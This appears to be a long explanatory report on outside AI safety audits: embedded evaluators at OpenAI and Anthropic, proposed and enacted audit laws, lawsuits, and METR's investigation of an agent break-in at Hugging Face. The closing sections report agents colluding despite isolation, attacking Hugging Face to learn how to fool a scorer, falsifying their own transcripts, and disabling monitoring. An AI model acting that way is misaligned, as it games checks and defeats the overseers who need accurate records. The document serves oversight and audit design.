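| Models | Internal access like that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | "Deep access" to internal models | Checkpoints from the largest reinforcement learning run | A handful, at least one of them internal only |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages open discussion | People OpenAI has approved | – | – | People OpenAI has approved |
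| Publication | No veto, and METR can dispute redactions | Two reports, with redactions whose effect Apollo can explain | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | – | A report with redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| Pay | None, under METR's general policy | – | – | None, under METR's general policy | None, but OpenAI pays for computing |

Apollo will examine four claims in two stages. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of the work as essential to the deal. The evidence includes relevant code, training data, rewards and reasoning, and Apollo can send its own queries to intermediate checkpoints. But UA.News reports that access covers only agreed claims and particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security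 risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

The limits on models and periods matter most for Apollo's third claim, that models have never attempted subversion during internal use. If Apollo examines two models over three months and finds no attempts, its finding covers only those models and months. If a third model had attempted subversion, OpenAI's broader claim would be false even though Apollo's finding was true.

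METR's work at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) let METR sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, and logs from the monitors that look for misaligned behaviour. METR sets its own priorities within that run and has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the alignment assessment is less extensive than METR proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

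Goodfire develops tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training runs, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that helps fix a model during training shouldn't also be the one to audit it independently, for the same reason that the company's own engineers shouldn't.

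Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will review selected tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They will also read many transcripts from past training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

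OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to check outsiders before giving them access to unreleased models. But the company might use the same power to exclude a well-known critic, so an evaluator should disclose how many of its people the company rejected and on which of these grounds.

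### What an employee tells an evaluator

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI lists the confirmation of employee discussions among its general protocols for embedded assessments, so the rule probably doesn't apply only to Apollo.

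Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues switched off a monitor for two weeks in July. There are three possible outcomes:

1. Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records and publishes it.
2. Apollo finds no proof, but OpenAI confirms the engineer's account, and Apollo publishes it.
3. Apollo finds no proof and OpenAI refuses to confirm. Apollo can report the refusal and its effect, but not that someone switched off the monitor.

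The rule has a sensible purpose, since the engineer may be mistaken or repeating gossip, and a false statement in Apollo's report would be hard to take back. But people often talk to an auditor because no document records what they know. Apollo also has access only to agreed periods, so it might be unable to look for the gap if July fell outside them. And when Apollo asks for confirmation, it shows OpenAI what somebody has said. With a short list of approved staff, OpenAI might easily guess who said it.

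It would be fairer to let the evaluator publish an unconfirmed account if two employees have given it separately and it is clearly marked as unconfirmed. OpenAI could then publish its denial beside the account.

Employees also have to feel safe enough to speak. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, argued on 12 October that OpenAI's latest firings exposed the risks of leaving AI companies to police themselves (*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026). The counterargument is that an employer has to be able to dismiss people who break its confidentiality rules, and that contact with outside evaluators can't excuse a leak.

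Which argument applies at OpenAI depends on why it dismissed these people, which the dismissals alone don't show. But even a justified dismissal may silence colleagues who don't know the reasons for it. A company that wants its employees to be frank with evaluators should write down in advance what employees may discuss. It could also let someone outside management review the dismissal of anyone who has spoken to an evaluator.

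### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

In September, Altman said that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers think the November terms fall well short of that, according to Boise State Public Radio. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts an Apollo evaluator, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said this matters because employees help evaluators to "find your blind spots". She also complained that no assessor can read internal messages.

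An evaluator who can interview only approved people about agreed subjects can check the answers to questions OpenAI expected. But an evaluator who can read internal messages might find a question that nobody thought to put in the agreement, such as why a team suddenly stopped using one of its monitors.

Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, objects that OpenAI gives different assessors very different amounts of time and access. Different tasks call for different access, so this doesn't prove much by itself. But four agreements don't amount to four complete examinations of OpenAI. Even Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

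OpenAI replies that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing its key safety claims. ITPro reports that OpenAI also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pact it signed in September.

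The lack of standards is a reason to start small, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's, because Anthropic had no standard to follow either when it gave METR broader access a month earlier. Mowshowitz seems right that people should be glad OpenAI has let in four credible groups, and should also make clear that it hasn't met Altman's commitment. OpenAI may still meet it, and Transluce expects broader and deeper access for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

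### Findings about models the public cannot use

The restriction on Transluce's report is more serious than most redactions. Transluce may examine at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but it can't publish any results about such models. Suppose it finds that OpenAI's tests work well on three released models but miss frequent deception in an internal one. Its public report could include only the three good results. Every sentence would be true, but readers might overestimate how well OpenAI's tests work.

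The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, so someone at OpenAI with authority over safety would learn of the problem. Outsiders would not, even though internal use of models is one of the main reasons for having evaluators inside the company. The lack of information about internal models in the report is therefore no reason for outsiders to feel reassured.

OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to keep an unreleased model's abilities secret. It could do so and still let Transluce publish a short verdict, such as "the tests missed an important problem in an internal model". Delaying publication would also be a reasonable compromise, as long as the agreement set the length of the delay beforehand.

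### Six people in a very large company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with risk reviews, training documents and incident reports. In his experience of auditing large organisations, two auditors make real findings where they have time to look, and the rest goes unexamined.

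A rough calculation shows when he is right. Suppose six evaluators work for 80 days and spend half their time reading transcripts, at 100 a day each. Together they would read 24,000. If the company has a million transcripts and the evaluators choose theirs at random, their chance of seeing a behaviour depends on how common it is:

| Transcripts that contain the behaviour | Share of all transcripts | Chance that the evaluators see at least one |
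|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | About 22% |
| 100 | 0.01% | About 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Almost certain |

Six people can therefore give a fairly good answer about a recurring fault. But they would probably miss something that happened only ten times, and ten attempts to escape from a test environment would be far too many.

Instead of choosing transcripts at random, evaluators can start with alerts from the company's monitors, but they then miss what the monitors miss. They can also have AI tools search all million transcripts, but the tools may judge them poorly. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated significantly worse than people's.

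The OpenAI pilot is the best answer to Krell. Two researchers found serious flaws in three weeks because they concentrated on one system. A small team can discover that a particular safeguard doesn't work, but would need far more people and time to establish that all of them do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building evaluations around specific safety claims, which suits small teams. Krell's test is whether Anthropic adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

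### Guests and bank examiners

People who share an office for months tend to become friends, adopt the same jargon and stop noticing the same things. So an embedded evaluator may go easy on colleagues even without a financial motive. It may also hesitate to publish a harsh report if the company could respond by ending the access it needs for its next one.

METR's record offers some reassurance that auditors can criticize a company they rely on. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risks of automating its research and judged that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a survey on the use of Anthropic's models had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. METR already relied on Anthropic's cooperation, but its staff were not yet working inside the company, so the review can't show how a year of working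 alongside Anthropic's employees will affect their judgment.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Krell thinks the comparison works against the company, since large banks get rotating teams of examiners and the process draws on decades of experience.

More importantly, METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can neither choose the examiner nor refuse to let one in. The experts cited by CNA worry that Anthropic and OpenAI both select their own reviewers. But METR has an advantage in that it can publish its findings about Anthropic, while examiners' reports on individual banks usually stay confidential.

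Rotation would be the easiest practice to borrow. If METR replaced two of its six researchers every four months, nobody would stay longer than a year, and most of the team would always be familiar with the company. Newcomers might also ask why the others had stopped worrying about a problem. But more people would learn Anthropic's secrets, which the company would understandably resist.

These agreements are too recent to judge mainly by their results. Transluce's six weeks began in December, and Apollo has promised its two reports but has not announced a start date. NPR's report, carried by Boise State Public Radio, credits outside evaluators with raising public awareness of safety risks. It also mentions a recent report that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up model development, which has raised concern about how close companies are to AI that can improve itself without people.

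On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot. The report may only restate the limits announced in November. Researchers at Nightingale fear that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If that happened, Apollo would have to use its right to explain what it couldn't assess, and OpenAI could not honestly present the result as a pass.

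## Licensed private auditors, government examiners or neither

METR and Apollo work inside Anthropic and OpenAI with those companies' permission. If a developer ended such an agreement now, no state law would require it to accept another auditor, because the first state requirement for outside audits doesn't take effect until 2028.

Among people who want to give audits legal force, some want governments to license private auditors, while others want governments to employ their own examiners. The White House has so far settled for a voluntary agreement. State attorneys general can sue a developer over a false safety claim, whether or not anyone has audited the claim.

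### A market of licensed auditors

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out a plan for "regulatory markets" in 2023. They start from the problem that governments lack the expertise to write detailed technical rules for AI and keep them up to date. Their plan works roughly like this:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, without prescribing how to test for it.
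2. It licenses private regulators whose methods look capable of achieving that outcome.
3. Each developer has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The private regulators compete for clients by finding better or cheaper methods.
5. The government checks the results and revokes the licences of regulators that fall short.

Suppose the government required every chatbot to give a crisis line in 98% of the relevant conversations. One licensed auditor might read a random sample from a tamper-evident log, and another might plant test conversations. The government would accept either method. But if it re-tested a chatbot that an auditor had passed and found a rate of 91%, that auditor could lose its licence.

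Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, promotes a similar plan with licensed "independent verification organizations". Scholl notes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that developers would join Fathom's scheme voluntarily, in return for partial protection from some kinds of liability. Scholl adds that the verification organizations, unlike the private regulators Hadfield and Clark propose, could not impose meaningful penalties on a client without dropping it. An auditor whose only sanction is to drop a client loses income whenever it uses that sanction.

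The liability protection gives developers a reason to join, but someone harmed by a certified product might find it harder to win compensation. The protection would also be worth most to developers that expect the most lawsuits.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that licensed verifiers could keep technical findings separate from political decisions. Scholl doubts this, because good evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics.

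### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would put a version of this market into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with bipartisan support. A developer's duties under the bill depend on its size, measured over the previous 36 months, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
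|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance |
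| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

Each year, an auditor checks whether a developer has substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor doesn't need a licence but must have shown that it can do the work. The developer must give the auditor access to the records, systems and staff it reasonably needs, but can require it to read sensitive material on site and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

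The bill has the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks, to make it harder for developers to pass with an easy one. Very large developers must also undergo the separate assessment of adequacy.

That assessment uses a broad test, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident.

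Two competent organizations could apply this test and disagree widely. Suppose one estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model helps cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and the other estimates a 1 in 50 chance. Their expected numbers of deaths would be 10 and 200. Each would then have to weigh its figure against benefits such as faster medical research, which are just as hard to estimate.

### What a verification organization could do

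An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it will keep up with new models. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would grant the licence only after finding that the plan is adequate and the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

Once hired, the organization must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften an unwelcome finding before officials see it. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the organization then has seven days to say whether it thinks that is enough. The organization must also describe in each report any material limits on what it could see, a right similar to one Apollo had to negotiate for at OpenAI.

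A verification organization cannot stop a release. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation for each day the violation continues.

The conflict-of-interest rules differ between the two kinds of audit. For the annual compliance audit, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. It is unclear whether this would exclude a firm such as Accenture, which earns money by installing Anthropic's products but might own no part of Anthropic. Verification organizations would have to report all their sources of money and prove their independence from the whole industry, which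 Accenture would find difficult. Much depends on regulations the Commerce Department has yet to write.

A verification organization would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer ignored its advice. It would therefore have a strong reason to document any weaknesses it found.

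On the other hand, the bill would protect it from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could win only by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that deliberate misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Insurers and auditors may demand some protection before they enter such a risky field, but this protection would cover even gross carelessness.

### State law and the bill's prospects

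The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of that risk, or incident reporting. The wording leaves room for argument over whether an obligation is "new" if a state enacted it before Congress acted. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, and could still protect children from harmful AI systems.

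According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, the sponsors want uniform national rules to replace differing state ones. This would spare developers from satisfying several auditors with different criteria, but it could end a stronger state requirement before the federal one starts. A very large developer would have at least a year to comply after the government licensed the first verification organization able to take on a client, and would never have to comply if no organization qualified.

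LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced. In mid-November, Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* described legislators as still debating AI regulation, including a bill to require independent security audits.

### Choosing the easiest auditor

Scholl thinks a developer that can choose its auditor will pick the fastest and cheapest, so auditors will do the minimum the government demands. He compares them with credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which also had government approval and whose clients could switch to a more lenient competitor. Penalties came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. More recently, the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, were fined just $745,000.

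Customers might not correct the problem either. People buying a building want it to meet strict fire rules because they would suffer in a fire. But a business buying access to a model might be happy with a lenient auditor if that meant more features, since much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

Supporters of licensing rely on the threat of revocation. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act because verification organizations would compete to improve their methods, and the government could revoke an organization's licence if its work proved faulty. An auditor that could lose its whole business over one bad assessment should be more careful than one that risks a small fine, but only if the threat is credible. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left, and they might be just as reluctant to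 close one of only three verification organizations.

His point about speed is weaker against this bill, because a developer could release a model without its auditor's approval, so a slow assessment wouldn't delay the launch. His point about leniency still applies, since the developer would choose the verification organization. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the findings, but the bill doesn't require routine re-checks like those in the Gujarat trial.

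Scholl also argues that assigning auditors at random would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. That seems too pessimistic, because a regulator could assign more developers to auditors whose earlier findings had held up when re-checked. Auditors would then compete on accuracy instead of on pleasing clients.

### Whether scarce auditors would protect incumbents

Another worry about compulsory audits is that the leading developers would book the few qualified auditors and leave none for newcomers. Suppose three licensed verification organizations can each handle two developers, and six developers have hired them on long contracts. A seventh developer then crosses the FRONTIER Act's top threshold. It has 90 days to hire an organization, after which it faces fines of up to $1 million a day, or about $180 million over six months.

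That would hurt, but not ruin, a company that has spent at least $10 billion on AI. The bill's high thresholds also protect smaller companies, which is one of its sponsors' main arguments. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin says the bill covers only a handful of companies and spares start-ups from red tape. The objection would be much stronger if a company with 30 employees had to hire the same auditors as OpenAI.

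High thresholds could leave dangerous models unaudited, because such models may become cheaper to train. The Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. A developer that trained a highly capable model for $500 million would avoid compulsory audits until its total AI spending passed $1 billion, however dangerous the model was.

A better way to help newcomers is to increase the number of auditors. The bill lets a verification organization hire specialist subcontractors, so a small biosecurity group could contribute even if it couldn't assess a whole company. It also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, to report every year on how many verification organizations exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out. It would be sensible to suspend the fines for any developer that can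 show that every licensed organization turned it away.

### Government examiners

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would start with government examiners because it sees no healthy market of private auditors today. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes two kinds of federal team. Evaluators would test the models, while a permanent oversight team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would inspect each developer's practices. The rules would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

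ARI would let private auditors check whether a developer follows its framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework is good enough. It regards that judgement as a matter of public policy, since it helps decide what the next set of safety standards should require. Private auditors would enter gradually, one type of risk at a time:

1. At the start, government examiners do all the checking.
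2. Once officials certify that enough qualified auditors exist, each developer also chooses an accredited private auditor.
3. Later, the developer chooses one private auditor and the government assigns another, while government examiners continue to do a share of the work.

Pairing a developer's chosen auditor with an assigned one would answer much of Scholl's objection. If the chosen auditor found 17 failures in 1,000 crisis conversations and the assigned one found 25 in the same conversations, the gap would prompt a review. An auditor that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer.

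ARI also differs from the FRONTIER Act on liability and state law. It would reduce auditors' legal protection as the public came to depend on their work, and a good audit would never protect a developer from a lawsuit. States could set stricter rules, and meeting the federal rules would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rules were at least as protective.

The plan assumes that the government can hire people able to examine the most advanced models. ARI expects the number of examinations to be a bigger constraint than the examiners' competence. That looks optimistic, because even METR, which does little besides evaluate such models, has struggled to find enough researchers. Special pay rules would help, but examiners might still leave for the companies they had just inspected, so ARI proposes limits on such moves.

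Government examiners may also face political pressure. ARI itself complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of advanced models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, an administration could use examinations to punish a developer it disliked or help one it favoured. ARI proposes writing the criteria into law and having emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government has asked a court to extend them. That would limit arbitrary orders, but a court would have more trouble detecting that examiners had gone easy on a favoured company.

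### The White House Accord

A voluntary agreement can start without waiting for Congress or a new corps of examiners. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor would break a public promise but face no penalty under it.

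Even so, if a company abandoned the Accord but still told customers that it followed it, a state could argue in court that the company had misled them. The company could avoid that risk by openly withdrawing.

### Laws in Illinois, California and Europe

Illinois has gone further than the White House. In July 2026, its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. California and New York had already imposed transparency and reporting duties on large AI developers, but Illinois is the first state to make them hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits become compulsory a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

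According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law requires a large developer to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally, and to update it every year. It also sets rules on what auditors can see and how developers keep and publish the results.

MS Law Group (2026) puts the threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue. A developer with $200 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in yearly AI spending would therefore be exempt from the Illinois audit, but the FRONTIER Act would require it to be audited. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act before 2028, the first Illinois audit might never happen.

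California has considered related bills. Under the 2025 version of SB 813, which resembled Fathom's plan, the state would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would have required auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits, and would have let the public report auditors' misconduct.

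The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could cause large-scale harm. They are exempt if a model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the required assessment. They are also exempt if they search early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one, although they must then allow for the added uncertainty. The second exemption keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking newcomers, but even the most established developers can use it.

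### Audits that begin too late

Accounting depends on records that a company makes as it operates. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but warns that without such records and truly independent verification, "oversight begins too late".

An accountant who audits a listed company can test entries that its staff made throughout the previous year, because the law already requires the company to keep proper books. The FRONTIER Act would let an AI auditor demand any relevant record and interview staff, but the auditor couldn't inspect a record that nobody had made. If engineers switched off a monitor in July and logged nothing, an auditor who arrived in January would have to rely on the engineers' memories.

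AI agents can create such gaps too. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, the Associated Press reports. A duty to keep records therefore has to require storing them where the agents can't reach them.

The main proposals and laws treat records, versions and independence very differently:

| Regime | Records made at the time | Fixed version of the standard | Auditor's financial independence |
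|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly compliance audit | No general duty, though developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours | Published framework, with reasons for major changes within 30 days | No financial interest on either side, and no payment by result |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment of adequacy | No general duty, but both sides keep reports and supporting material for five years | The developer sends officials the framework that applied in the assessed period | Independence from the whole AI industry, under rules still to come |
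| ARI's proposal | Yes for the automation of AI research, with quarterly reports | Public catalogue of frameworks, and federal standards revised on a fixed cycle | Fees through a public fund, and a cap on income from one developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Retention rules for audit results | Published framework, updated yearly | The auditor must be an independent third party |
| EU Code of Practice | Documentation that developers must keep up to date | Version number, date and change log | Evaluators must be independent |
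| White House Accord | No enforceable duty | No enforceable duty | No enforceable duty |

None of these regimes requires a tamper-evident log. The FRONTIER Act comes close to solving the problem of versions, because officials would receive the exact framework that applied during the period under assessment. The EU Code requires developers to number and date each version, but the public may not see the full text.

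Congress may not have to rewrite the FRONTIER Act to fix the gap in records. The bill lists topics that the Commerce Department's minimum requirements for frameworks must cover, and the department could probably add a duty to log safety tests and changes to monitoring. Putting the duty in the bill would be safer, since a later administration could weaken a regulation more easily than a law.

### Punishing a false safety claim

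A state can use existing consumer-protection laws, which ban deceptive business practices, to punish a company for misleading the public. Officials can compare what the company told people with what it did. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging among other things that they had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.

The FRONTIER Act's own rule on false claims is narrower. A developer couldn't knowingly give inaccurate information in the reports it must publish about its models. It would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. The rule wouldn't cover false reassurance in a blog post, so officials would still need the general law for that.

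California sued OpenAI under the state's general laws on 16 November 2026, in what Reuters describes as the first case by a state over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which concerns harm to a whole community.

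The state supports its deception claim by contrasting OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing with its alleged conduct. The complaint alleges that the company broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. It also points out that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

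The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A company could protect itself against deception claims by promising less, but if the state wins on nuisance, a developer that had never made a safety claim could still be liable for dangerous tests.

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. It also told the Associated Press that since the attack it has strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Reuters reports that OpenAI adopted rules in September for disclosing such incidents even when their significance is uncertain.

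These steps are relevant to whether a court still needs to order changes, but they don't show whether OpenAI's assurances were true before the attack. Other labs' having the same problem doesn't show that either, although it may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than they were. To decide whether the assurances were true, a court would need their exact wording, the internal policies in force at the time, and records of what the testers did. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

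The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted one misleading statement as a separate violation for each of a million Californians the statement reached, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

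California also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. A judge who granted one would need somebody to check that OpenAI complied, and could appoint an independent monitor who reported to the court. OpenAI could not dismiss the monitor, but the appointment would come only after months or years of litigation, and by then the company would probably be testing much more capable models.

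## How much an outside examination can establish

Suppose an auditor with a complete log, a fixed standard and no ties to the company finds that the invented chatbot gave a crisis line in 98.6% of the relevant conversations. This result meets version 1.2 of the chatbot's standard, but people disagree about whether it shows that the chatbot is safe. Optimists think that good records, clear standards and independent auditors can together justify that conclusion. Sceptics think they can only show that a system followed certain rules in the cases somebody examined.

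The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face helps test both views. Three outside researchers investigated it with access to the AI agents' written reasoning and described in detail what they couldn't establish.

### Six days at OpenAI

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices in late July and August, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use.

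METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether the test contributed. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked.

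OpenAI supplied two main sets of records. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The researchers also spoke to nine OpenAI staff in some depth. They couldn't experiment with the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

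They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. The agents had quickly found other ways to produce the right answers, but they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained improperly. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI wasn't running that check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

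### Finding out what was missing

At first, the researchers didn't know how much of the attack their records covered. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this set, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

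OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the researchers traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, 93 of them to the exact action. With one miss in 100, they could be 95% confident that the set included the agents that wrote at least 95% of the messages. Individual transcripts still had gaps, so METR estimated that it had covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

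But both records came from OpenAI, so the comparison couldn't have exposed anything the company had removed from both. METR saw no sign of such removal, and OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted.

The original plan allowed only two days on site. During the third visit, the researchers learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If they had published after two days, they could have warned readers that their data might be incomplete, but they would not have known about the falsification.

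At least 96 transcripts contained faked output, where the record showed a result the agent's command had never produced. The fakes the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones. They also couldn't rule out changes to the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the system that held it. A company can therefore hand over its records in good faith and still mislead an auditor. As in the tests by Dai and colleagues, a hash chain wouldn't have exposed the faked output.

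Records held by someone else were more useful. Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show that the agents lost access at that time.

### AI agents as examiners

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each had only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read all 1,300. The researchers therefore had AI agents search and classify the material, and read selected passages themselves. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly.

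Some of the agents' mistakes were basic. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote after the report came out that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

A more worrying problem was that the researchers mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, and about 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent-looking description, and the AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too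 bad, because other agents had approved the change.

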